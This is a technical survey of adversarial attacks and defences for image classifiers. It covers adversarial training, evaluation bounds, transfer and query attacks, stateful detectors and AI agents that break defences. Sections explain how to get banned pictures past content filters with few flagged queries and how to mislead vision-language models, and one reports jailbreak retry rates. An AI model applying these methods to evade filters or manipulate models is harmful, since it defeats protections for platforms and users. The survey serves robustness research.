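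θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x is a picture from the data D, y is its true label, and L is the loss, called the cost J in the earlier attack formulas. Inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that maximizes the loss on one picture. Outside them, training adjusts θ to minimize the average of these worst losses. The defender therefore commits to a classifier first, and the attacker then responds to it.

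Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network. Bartoldson and colleagues approximate the solution with ten steps of PGD, starting from a random change within the budget and moving each pixel value by 2 out of 255 per step. The attack has to run again whenever the parameters change, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual. Training their best classifier took 300 million distinct synthetic pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

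### An upper and a lower bound

Testing the finished classifier has the same weakness as training it, because the attack may miss a change that would have worked. Here r*(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel picture x, with r*(x) = 0 if it mislabels the clean picture. True robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of pictures for which r*(x) is larger than ε. An attack that succeeds with a change of size d(x) shows only that r*(x) is no larger than d(x), so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

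A certified guarantee gives a bound from the other side. For some classifiers, a mathematical proof shows that no change up to a size c(x) can alter a correct label. The three quantities then satisfy

$$\text{share}\big[c(x) > \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; \text{share}\big[r^*(x) > \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; \text{share}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

Suppose a classifier still labels 600 of 1,000 pictures correctly under attack, and a proof shows that no permitted attack can make it mislabel 450 of those. Its true robust accuracy is then between 45 and 60 per cent. For the other 150 pictures, nobody has found a working attack or proved that none exists.

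Classifiers that allow such proofs have so far been weaker in practice. *LipShiFT* (2025) lists one that classifies 78.5 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 71.3 per cent under a strong set of attacks limited to a straight-line (L2) distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. The best classifier hardened by adversarial training still classifies 87.28 per cent of the pictures correctly at a distance of 0.5, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

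### Choosing the best attack for each image

Most papers now measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels. Its loss uses differences between the classifier's raw scores, which avoids the rounding that can reduce a gradient to zero.
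- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces another label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It needs no gradients.

An image counts as lost if any of the four succeeds, so the attacker in effect picks the best method for each image.

The difference from a single attack is modest when that attack is already strong. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures for four hardened ImageNet classifiers with ε = 4/255. The last column, which the paper does not report, is the attack success rate among photographs that the classifier classified correctly before the attack.

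| Classifier | Clean accuracy | After 100 steps of PGD | After AutoAttack | AutoAttack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-101** | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 40.6% |
| **ViT-B/16** | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 33.5% |
| **ConvNeXt-L** | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 23.7% |
| **Swin-L** | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 21.8% |

AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points more than PGD does, with the largest difference on the weakest classifier. Leaving out part of the suite raises the measured accuracy. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran only three of AutoAttack's attacks on a quarter of the test pictures, and its accuracies were about half a point above the published ones.

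AutoAttack offers no way to tell how far its result is from the true worst case. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this gap by comparing AutoAttack's result with those of a larger pool of attacks. Their attacks search for the smallest change to each image that fools the classifier, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. For each image, they keep the smallest change found by any attack in the pool. They then score individual attacks and combinations of attacks by how closely the results match this best result over all budgets, with 100 per cent for a perfect match.

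Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they also built combinations that need less. Their procedure repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack improves the score most per unit of computation. They tested the combinations on 13 hardened classifiers they had not used to build them. When the limit applied to the largest change in any pixel value, AutoAttack scored between 98.3 and 99.7 per cent, and the largest new combination between 99.1 and 99.9. The gap was wider when the limit applied to straight-line distance. AutoAttack scored as low as 93.7 per cent on one ImageNet classifier, where the new combination reached 98.4.

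These scores suggest that AutoAttack misses little under the usual L∞ limit, at least on conventionally hardened classifiers. The gap could still be large, because the reference is only the best result from one pool of attacks, and all of them may fail on the same image.

Scionis and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences depends on ε. All ten of their ImageNet classifiers moved at least two places as the L∞ budget varied. At zero budget the ranking depends only on clean accuracy, so some reordering is unavoidable. They saw only one pair of classifiers change places above the standard budget.

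### The best results, and their cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence when those attacks are stronger. The table shows the most robust classifiers on it, as Bunzel reported them in July 2026. Amini and colleagues built both in 2024 with MeanSparse, a method they apply after training.

| Pictures | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
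|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 19.6% |
| **ImageNet** | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

An attacker who knows everything about these classifiers therefore fails on about four in five of the pictures they label correctly when clean. The two rows are not directly comparable, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many categories but its attacker gets half the budget.

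A newer result is higher but harder to interpret. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 76.63 per cent on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, without adversarial training. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards the same rhythm. The oscillators start from random states, so the same picture can produce different gradients on each run, and the attack has to average over 20 runs at every step. For this reason, Habibi and colleagues cite the leaderboard figures as context and don't claim a direct comparison. They also ran attacks that don't use the network's gradients, but these are a weak test of a classifier that uses randomness. Their classifier is also less accurate on clean pictures than the large adversarially trained ones.

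Hardening lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The best unhardened classifiers reach 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 per cent on ImageNet, 5.9 and 12.2 points above the two hardened classifiers in the table. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each hardened classifier on the leaderboard with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

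Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how many pictures come from attackers. If an ordinary classifier mislabels every attacked picture and all errors are equally bad, the hardened ImageNet classifier makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 16 per cent of pictures are adversarial. For CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 7 per cent. If one successful attack is far worse than one ordinary mistake, hardening is worthwhile at a much lower percentage.

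More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many classifiers of different sizes and, extrapolating from the results, predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent however large the classifier and its training set become. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors.

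### Adversarial images that fool people too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the curve levels off below 100 per cent because some attacked pictures no longer show what their labels say. The contest keeps the original label for any change within the budget, on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. If an attack makes a horse unrecognisable, the classifier is still marked wrong for not answering "horse", even though the fault lies with the label.

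They took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best classifier mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. Some had become too unclear to identify, and for 39 per cent of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the classifier.

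Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. The effect on the attack success rate is less certain, because some of those pictures may have been misclassified before the attack. The classifier's clean accuracy was 93.68 per cent, so 632 of the 2,629 errors were present before the attack, and the attack caused the other 1,997, a success rate of 21.3 per cent. Removing the invalid pictures would lower that rate to 14.7 per cent if all 727 were among the attack's successes, or to 20.5 per cent if they included all 632 earlier errors.

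The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the ones that fool a good classifier are harder than average. Still, every rater did at least 21 per cent worse on the attacked versions, so the attack itself clearly changed what people saw. Three raters from the same team are enough to show that invalid pictures exist, but too few to estimate precisely how many there are.

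Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a similar effect with his own defence. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of labels. Most people called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the classifier did, although no pixel value had changed by more than 8 units. Fort chose both pictures himself, so they illustrate the effect without showing how common it is.

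People can notice that a picture has been altered and still label it correctly. In an experiment in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), viewers noticed the alteration more than half the time at ε = 4/255 and over 80 per cent of the time at 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget. A human checker might therefore catch many of the attacks that count as successes at that budget.

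Hardened classifiers sometimes make the same mistakes as people, but that does not show that they see as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested whether they do with 1,008 computer-generated pictures, each designed to make two hardened ImageNet classifiers disagree with high confidence. The pictures did not start from a source image, so there was no limit on changes to one. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched a person's choice about half the time, but this was almost inevitable because the two classifiers always chose opposite labels, so their rates of agreement with people on each picture add up to 100 per cent.

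A fairer test used 17 hardened classifiers that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent. Hardened classifiers evidently share some of people's judgements but also make mistakes that people don't, so invalid pictures can explain only part of their failures.

### Defences that fell to tailored attacks

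A defence can do well against a standard attack because it blocks the specific way that attack works. Researchers therefore also write adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of how the defence works. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. Breaking one defence no longer counts as much of a research result, so attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen defences at a time.

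Attackers broke many of these defences with two ways of repairing the gradient. If a defence compresses the picture first, the compression has no useful gradient. The attacker therefore runs the real compression when computing the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if compression left the picture unchanged. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws of the noise.

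*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests such repairs as defences for AI agents that look at pictures on web-shop pages. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, JPEG compression gave a robust accuracy of 40.0 per cent and added noise gave 39.6 per cent. When the attacker took the defence into account, these figures fell to 8.3 and 12.1 per cent. The test had only 60 cases, but these drops are well outside its margin of error.

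Attackers can make mistakes too, and a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound only if every attacked image stays within the budget. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the accuracy of Fort's defence almost to zero. Fort found that their program ran up to 20 rounds and let each round change the image by 8 units from the previous round's result, instead of from the source image. The total change reached about 16 units after two rounds and 24 after three, and could reach 160. The attackers acknowledged the error. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a robust accuracy of more than 20 per cent on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 categories. He used a stronger version of the defence than the one Zhang and colleagues had attacked, so the error does not explain the whole difference between the two results.

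### AI agents that write the attacks

Experts need time to adapt an attack to each new defence, and most of the work is programming. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that, for image classifiers, simple algorithms such as PGD break defences far more effectively than people working by hand. The expert's main job is to put the defence into a form that such an algorithm can run on.

AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents can break defences against adversarial images. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course on testing robustness. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. Carlini, Rando and colleagues count a defence as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. Their success rates are therefore shares of defences,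 whereas most rates in this field are shares of images.

The agent was guided through four steps. The table shows for how many of the 51 research defences the best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed each step.

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| **Run the defence on an image and get probabilities** | 31 |
| **Make the computation usable for gradients** | 22 |
| **Run a single-step attack** | 13 |
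| **Run a many-step attack** | 11 |

The agent failed on twenty defences at the first step, before attempting any attack. Old software caused much of the trouble. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. On the tidy course versions, an agent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24. The cost was about 50 cents to 4 dollars per defence.

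A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports faster progress on the research code, with Claude Opus 4 breaking 30 per cent of the defences and a combination of agents breaking 37 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a follow-up project on language models. In it, attacks that AI agents had developed on other models succeeded every time against a hardened one, while the best earlier method succeeded 56 per cent of the time.

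If this work becomes cheap, researchers could test a new defence against a tailored attack before publication, and fewer inflated robustness figures would be published. The agents could also help someone attack a working system if they have its code and parameters.

### Classifiers that may refuse to answer

Some defences let the classifier refuse a picture, for example when its confidence is low or a separate detector flags the picture as altered. An attacker who needs a wrong label must then fool the classifier and avoid a refusal with the same image. Suppose a classifier has the following results on 1,000 pictures, first when it must always answer and then when it may refuse.

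| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean, must answer** | 800 | 200 | – |
| **Attacked, must answer** | 600 | 400 | – |
| **Clean, may refuse** | 740 | 80 | 180 |
| **Attacked, may refuse** | 480 | 120 | 400 |

Letting the classifier refuse to answer cuts the share of attacked pictures given a wrong label from 40 to 12 per cent. But the share without a right label, which counts refusals, rises from 40 to 52 per cent. The share with a wrong label matters to someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, if refused pictures go to a human moderator. The share without a right label matters to someone who only wants the classifier to stop working, and 52 per cent may understate how often they would succeed, since an attack aimed at causing refusals could cause more of them. Accuracy among the pictures answered is 80 per cent under attack, which looks better than either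 of the other figures.

Refusals on clean pictures also belong in the comparison, because a classifier that refused everything would never give an attacker a wrong label but would be useless. In the example, the classifier loses 60 right answers on clean pictures by refusing.

Detectors that flag altered images have failed much as other defences have, even though detecting an alteration seems easier than working out what the image originally showed. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in a single paper in 2017. An attacker who knows the detector can include its output in the loss and search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

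Florian Tramèr, a co-author of AutoAdvExBench, proved that the two tasks are closely related. Let g be a classifier that may refuse. Say that g holds on a picture x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, gives either the right label or a refusal. Tramèr's reduction turns g into a classifier h that always answers such pictures correctly at half the budget:

1. Given an input z, h searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that g does not refuse.
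2. It returns the label that g gives to that image.

Suppose z is an altered version of x, within ε/2 of it. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and g does not refuse x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. On such an image, g either gives the right label or refuses, and the search excludes images that g refuses, so the label must be right.

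A similar argument works in the other direction. In theory, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can withstand twice that budget, ε, on the same pictures if it refuses any input for which some image within ε/2 would get a different label.

Nobody could run either construction on real pictures, because the search covers far too many images. The reduction is still useful for checking published claims. If a detector really holds on 75 per cent of ImageNet photographs at ε = 8/255, then some classifier, however slow, must have a robust accuracy of at least 75 per cent at 4/255. The best practical classifier on RobustBench reaches 62.12 per cent. The claim about the detector could still be true, since a classifier with unlimited time might beat every practical one, but it is more likely that the detector's evaluation missed an attack.

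## Attackers without the model: transfer, queries and repeated attempts

An attacker who cannot get the target classifier's parameters can still craft an adversarial image by using other classifiers that perform the same task, or by querying the target and using its outputs. The first method leaves no trace until the attacker submits the finished image, but that image often fails to fool the target. Querying the target works more reliably, but it takes hundreds or thousands of submissions, and a content filter would flag many of them.

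### Building the image on another model

A transfer attack runs a white-box method on a surrogate and then submits the result to the victim. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe the version that won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest. For untargeted attacks, it works as follows:

1. The attacker collects several classifiers with the same categories as the victim. The winners used eight, four of them hardened.
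2. For each category, the attacker averages the raw scores of all eight, so that the group behaves like one classifier.
3. The attacker computes the gradient of this combined classifier's cost, adds it to a running total of earlier gradients, and moves every pixel value a small step according to the sign of the total.
4. After ten such steps, the attacker submits the image.

The running total g is called momentum:

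$$g_{N+1} = \mu\, g_N + \frac{\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{true})}{\lVert \nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{true}) \rVert_1}, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\big\{X_N^{adv} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{N+1})\big\}$$

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives every step equal weight. With μ = 0 this is the basic iterative method. The winners used μ = 1, so old gradients count as much as the newest. They reasoned that a single step is too crude to make a strong attack, while many independent steps overfit the surrogate. Momentum smooths the steps, and averaging over surrogates makes the attack depend less on any one of them.

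Without such aids, transfer can be very weak. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models that compare two satellite images and mark what has changed. They used ordinary PGD with ε = 2/255 and measured the share of each model's accuracy score that the attack removed. The average was 88 per cent when they attacked a model directly and 4 per cent when they made the images using a different model. The highest transfer result, 27 per cent, was between two models that share the same image-processing core. Yu and colleagues warn that the 4 per cent figure does not show the models are secure, because they tried neither methods designed for transfer nor queries to the attacked model.

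A high transfer rate can also come from larger changes to the image or from queries to the target, rather than from a better surrogate. Lee and colleagues fooled an unseen detector of fake pictures on 39.6 per cent of pictures with a tuned blend of three attacks, but on only 1 per cent with an equal blend. The tuned images differed far more from the originals, with an average similarity of 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.96 for the equal blend. The formula for tuning the blend also includes a black-box model's response. If that model was the target, some of the gain came from queries.

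### Choosing the surrogate

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, tested 48 ImageNet classifiers as both surrogates and victims, on 100 photographs that all 48 label correctly. They argue that judging a surrogate by its success rate alone is misleading, because an attack on a hardened surrogate needs large changes to the image, which fool most weaker victims whatever their direction. So they measured how far the image must move in the direction found by attacking the surrogate before the victim mislabels it.

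Their score compares this distance with two others. Write D_transfer for the average change that a transfer attack needs, D_white for the change a white-box attack on the victim needs, and D_query for the change that remains after 2,000 queries to the victim. Then

$$T = \frac{D_{query} - D_{transfer}}{D_{query} - D_{white}}$$

A score of 1 means transfer is as good as having the victim's parameters, and 0 means it is only as good as querying. A negative score means the attacker would have done better to query. If the three averages are 5, 1 and 9, T is 0.5.

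To fool one victim classifier on half the photographs, the white-box attack needed a typical change of 0.19 units out of 255 per pixel value, and the query attack needed 9.7, about fifty times as much. The table shows where the best of the three transfer attacks tested falls between these two reference attacks, averaged over victims. The attacker never has a surrogate with the same design as the victim.

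| How the attacker picks surrogates | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| **At random** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Most similar answers to the victim's** | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| **Best results on the attacker's other models** | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| **Both criteria combined** | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| **Best possible choice** | 0.52 | 0.72 |

A single random surrogate is on average worse than none, partly because T uses averages, which a few very bad images can dominate. For one photograph of a mouse, the best surrogate's direction needed a change of 5.6 units, a random one's needed 35.9, and the worst one's needed 87.8, which ruined the picture.

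The attacker submits 200 ordinary photographs to the victim to compare answers. Testing each surrogate's images on the other models locally raises the score from −0.16 to 0.38 without contacting the victim, and the queries add little after that. Using more surrogates does not always help. Against one victim, three well-chosen surrogates scored 0.56, while twenty random ones scored 0.47.

These scores somewhat overstate how well transfer works, because Maho and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how far to move along the surrogate's direction. A real attacker would need a few queries to find that distance, or would have to guess and risk not moving far enough.

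### Estimating a direction from the victim's answers

If the classifier returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making many small random changes to the picture and measuring how much each one lowers the probability of the true class. The defender can hinder this by rounding the probabilities or adding noise to them.

Many systems return only a label or a decision to accept or reject. Most changes to a picture then have no visible effect, because the label stays the same. The attacker therefore works at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can alter the label. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, break such attacks down into their parts. One called HopSkipJump proceeds like this:

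1. Start from a picture that the victim already labels differently, such as a photograph of something else. Blend it with the source image, and repeatedly halve the interval between a blend with the wrong label and one with the right label, until the blend lies almost on the boundary.
2. Add n small random changes r₁, …, rₙ to this blend, one at a time, and submit each result. Record z = +1 if the label is wrong and z = −1 if it is right.
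3. Average the changes, reversing those that led to the right label.
4. Move the blend in the resulting direction, go back towards the source image until the boundary is reached again, and repeat.

The estimated direction is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, r_i$$

Suppose a picture had only two numbers, and the label became wrong whenever the first one rose. The changes (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) give a wrong label, while (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) give the right one. Reversing the last two and averaging all four gives (1, 0), the direction that makes the label wrong, because the changes to the irrelevant second number cancel out. In a picture of 150,528 numbers, the irrelevant parts of random changes cancel much less completely, so the attack needs many queries for each step.

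RayS, an attack designed for the L∞ budget, searches over patterns of pixel changes without estimating a gradient. It raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, reverses the signs of the changes within a rectangle, and keeps the new pattern if a smaller change is now enough to fool the classifier. On an ordinary ResNet-50, RayS needed 328 queries to bring the median change down to 8/255, the point at which half the photographs have a working adversarial version within the budget. HopSkipJump needed 3,591. The first attack of this type, from 2017, took over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

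### Queries that raise an alarm

Counting all queries equally makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each. But someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter risks losing the account each time the filter recognises the picture, while harmless uploads cost almost nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{total}\, c_0 + Q_{flagged}\, c_{flagged}$$

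where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. By this measure RayS looks less cheap, since the victim recognised the original class in 244 of its 328 queries. Every other attack they tested also had at least half its queries flagged.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by searching for the boundary from the side the filter accepts. Suppose the boundary could lie at any of 1,000 points between an accepted picture and the banned source image. Repeatedly halving the interval takes about 10 queries, of which the filter flags about 5. Moving one point at a time from the accepted picture takes up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. The attacker can also take large steps until the first flag and then small ones within the last interval, which requires about 63 queries and produces two flags. Searching from the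 accepted side does not help with the random changes in HopSkipJump's second step, because about half of them fall on the flagged side whatever the attacker does.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried the cautious version of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 pictures. It needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, which is visible but leaves the content recognisable. The original RayS needed 172. The detector was harder to fool than the research models, probably because it accepts only whole-number pixel values, so the attacker can't detect small improvements. Facebook's published rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations. Under that rule, the attacker would need about 12 accounts for one picture with the cautious attack and 25 with the original.

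An attacker who does not mind which picture gets through can have far fewer uploads flagged by using transfer. If each new picture has a 20 per cent chance of getting through, the attacker can expect four flagged uploads before the first success. Transfer leads to fewer flagged uploads than the cautious query attack whenever more than about one picture in 80 gets through.

### Defences that remember earlier queries

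A query attack submits many nearly identical pictures, which a defender can notice by keeping a record. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed comparing each new query with earlier ones. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), this system keeps a separate history for each account, measures the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries, and bans the account if that distance is too small. Because an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts, *Blacklight* (2020) compares queries from all accounts. It uses short digital fingerprints of parts of each picture to make the search fast, and rejects queries that match. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that *Blacklight* reduced the success of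 some attacks to zero.

Attackers responded by making their queries less alike. They can adjust the size and direction of each change so that their queries stay just below the similarity threshold. If the defender then lowers the threshold, more innocent users trigger it, such as those whose security cameras send long runs of almost identical frames.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tries to separate the two cases by also tracking the classifier's probabilities over time. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the probabilities follow a pattern. Lee, Fang and Chang expect the probabilities for camera frames to vary independently. Their system detected every attack sequence in the tests, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for an earlier defence.

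Even a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent may be too high for automatic bans. If 100 of 100,000 sequences are attacks and the system catches them all, it also flags about 6,000 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 60 is real. Checking past queries also cannot stop an attacker whose first submission is an image that transfers. The 200 photographs that Maho and colleagues use to compare surrogates would probably go unnoticed too, because they are ordinary pictures that don't especially resemble one another.

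### When five tries are worth no more than one

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With p = 20 per cent and five tries, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

A published success rate of 20 per cent does not tell an attacker whether the formula applies. It could mean that every image works one time in five, or that a fifth of images always work and the rest never do. If image i succeeds with probability p_i on each try, the chance of success within k tries on one randomly assigned image is the average over all n images:

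$$P_k^{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

This is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average p, and it is lower whenever images differ in p. As the number of tries grows, it approaches the share of images that can succeed at all. All three cases in the table have a 20 per cent success rate on the first try.

| How the 20 per cent arises | Five tries, one fixed image | Five random images |
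|---|---|---|
| **Every image works 20% of the time** | 67% | 67% |
| **Half work 40% of the time, half never** | 46% | 67% |
| **20% always work, the rest never** | 20% | 67% |

Attempts are independent, as the formula requires, when the attacker changes the picture each time, because each new picture is a fresh draw. Submitting the same file again to a classifier without randomness always gives the same answer. New adversarial versions of one picture fall between these two cases, probably nearer to the last row, because in Katzir and Elovici's tests, versions of the same handwritten digit fooled almost the same share of networks.

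Attacks on language models show the same effect. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how often models complied with plainly worded harmful requests, on a single try and at least once in 15 tries. The rate rose from 4.6 to 7 per cent for GPT-4o and from 31 to 56 per cent for GPT-3.5. If the tries had been independent, it would have reached 51 per cent for GPT-4o and more than 99 per cent for GPT-3.5, so most requests that failed once evidently kept failing.

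The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failure. A query attack uses the classifier's response to each attempt to improve the next, so a later attempt may be likely to succeed even if the first hundred produced no usable image.

### Who has to commit first

Attackers can adapt to a finished classifier if they can query it or have its parameters, but not if they rely on transfer. The 2017 competition shows how much this difference matters, because teams submitted their attacks and defences as finished programs without seeing their opponents' entries. They had only the scores from three practice rounds to help them improve their own entries.

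The organisers received 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted ones and 107 defences. They ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished photographs, with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 units out of 255, and then ran the defences on the resulting images. They ranked each entry by its average score against all opponents, and afterwards calculated how each did against its most damaging opponent. The table gives the share of images labelled correctly for defences and the share mislabelled for attacks.

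| Entry | Average over opponents | Worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence ranked 1st** | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| **Defence ranked 24th** | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| **Best baseline defence** | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| **Untargeted attack ranked 1st** | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| **Untargeted attack ranked 2nd** | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| **Baseline attack (fast method)** | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The winning defence used a specially trained network to remove perturbations before classifying the picture. It did very well against the attacks overall, many of which were weak, but one attack cut its accuracy to 11.8 per cent. The defence in 24th place had by far the highest worst-case accuracy. The baseline defence was a publicly available network, and the winning attack used a network of the same type as one of its surrogates, so some attackers had nearly white-box access to the baseline.

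These figures also give a rough price for moving first. Let s(a, d) be the share of images on which attack a fools defence d. For any set of entries,

$$\max_a \min_d s(a,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a s(a,d)$$

When the attacker in the competition committed first and the defender picked the best reply, the attacker's highest possible success rate was 34.1 per cent, from the attack ranked second. When the defender committed first, the lowest success rate it could guarantee was 46.4 per cent, which is the error rate of the 24th-ranked defence against its worst opponent. Moving second therefore raised the attacker's success rate by about 12 percentage points, provided the defender chose the defence with the lowest worst-case error rate. A defender who chose the top-ranked defence instead would have faced a success rate of 88 per cent.

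Real attackers who act after the defence is chosen can do better than the worst-case score indicates, because they can design a new attack against that defence. They can also use a different attack on each image, whereas the score is based on one attack applied to all 5,000.

Targeted attacks did much worse. The best averaged 40.2 per cent, and each failed every time against at least one defence. The winning team had seen no transfer in its own targeted tests, so it attacked well-known public networks, presumably hoping that opponents had built on them.

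### Images that mislead vision-language models

Since then, targeted transfer has become much more effective, at least against vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. That figure does not cover the Claude and Gemini models the paper also tested.

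Their method, M-Attack, starts with a source image and a target image, and aims to make the victim report the target's content when shown the altered source. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, a public model that converts a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. At each step, the attack takes a random crop covering at least half of the source image, enlarges it to full size, and changes its pixels within the budget to bring the crop's embedding closer to the target's.

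The cropping matters because it forces recognisable details of the target into many parts of the picture. Li and colleagues found that earlier attacks mostly produced changes that looked like evenly spread noise. When they matched whole pictures instead of crops, the embeddings came closest to the target on the surrogates, but the images had the lowest success rate on the victims.

A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Li and colleagues used 100 photographs from the 2017 competition, and 1,000 for a further comparison, and scored the answers in two ways. One method checks for keywords that describe the target image, and the other, called GPTScore, uses a language model to measure how similar two descriptions are. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) follows the second approach, comparing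 short captions that the attacked model produces for the target and adversarial images.

A high judged score shows that the victim's description has moved towards the target's content, though the description could still mention the source's content as well. Some pairs of pictures have similar captions before any attack, so the score needs to be compared with the score for the unaltered source image, just as the 2016 photographs needed clean prints for comparison. The success rate also depends on how much similarity the researchers require. A caption is weak evidence about how the model would answer a specific question, such as whether a photographed form is signed.

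The score can also miss damage. When one earlier attack failed to make the model describe the target, 75 per cent of Gemini 2.0's answers and 21 per cent of GPT-4o's were vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". These answers are failures for an attacker who wants the target described, but they might satisfy one who only wants to stop the model from reading the picture.

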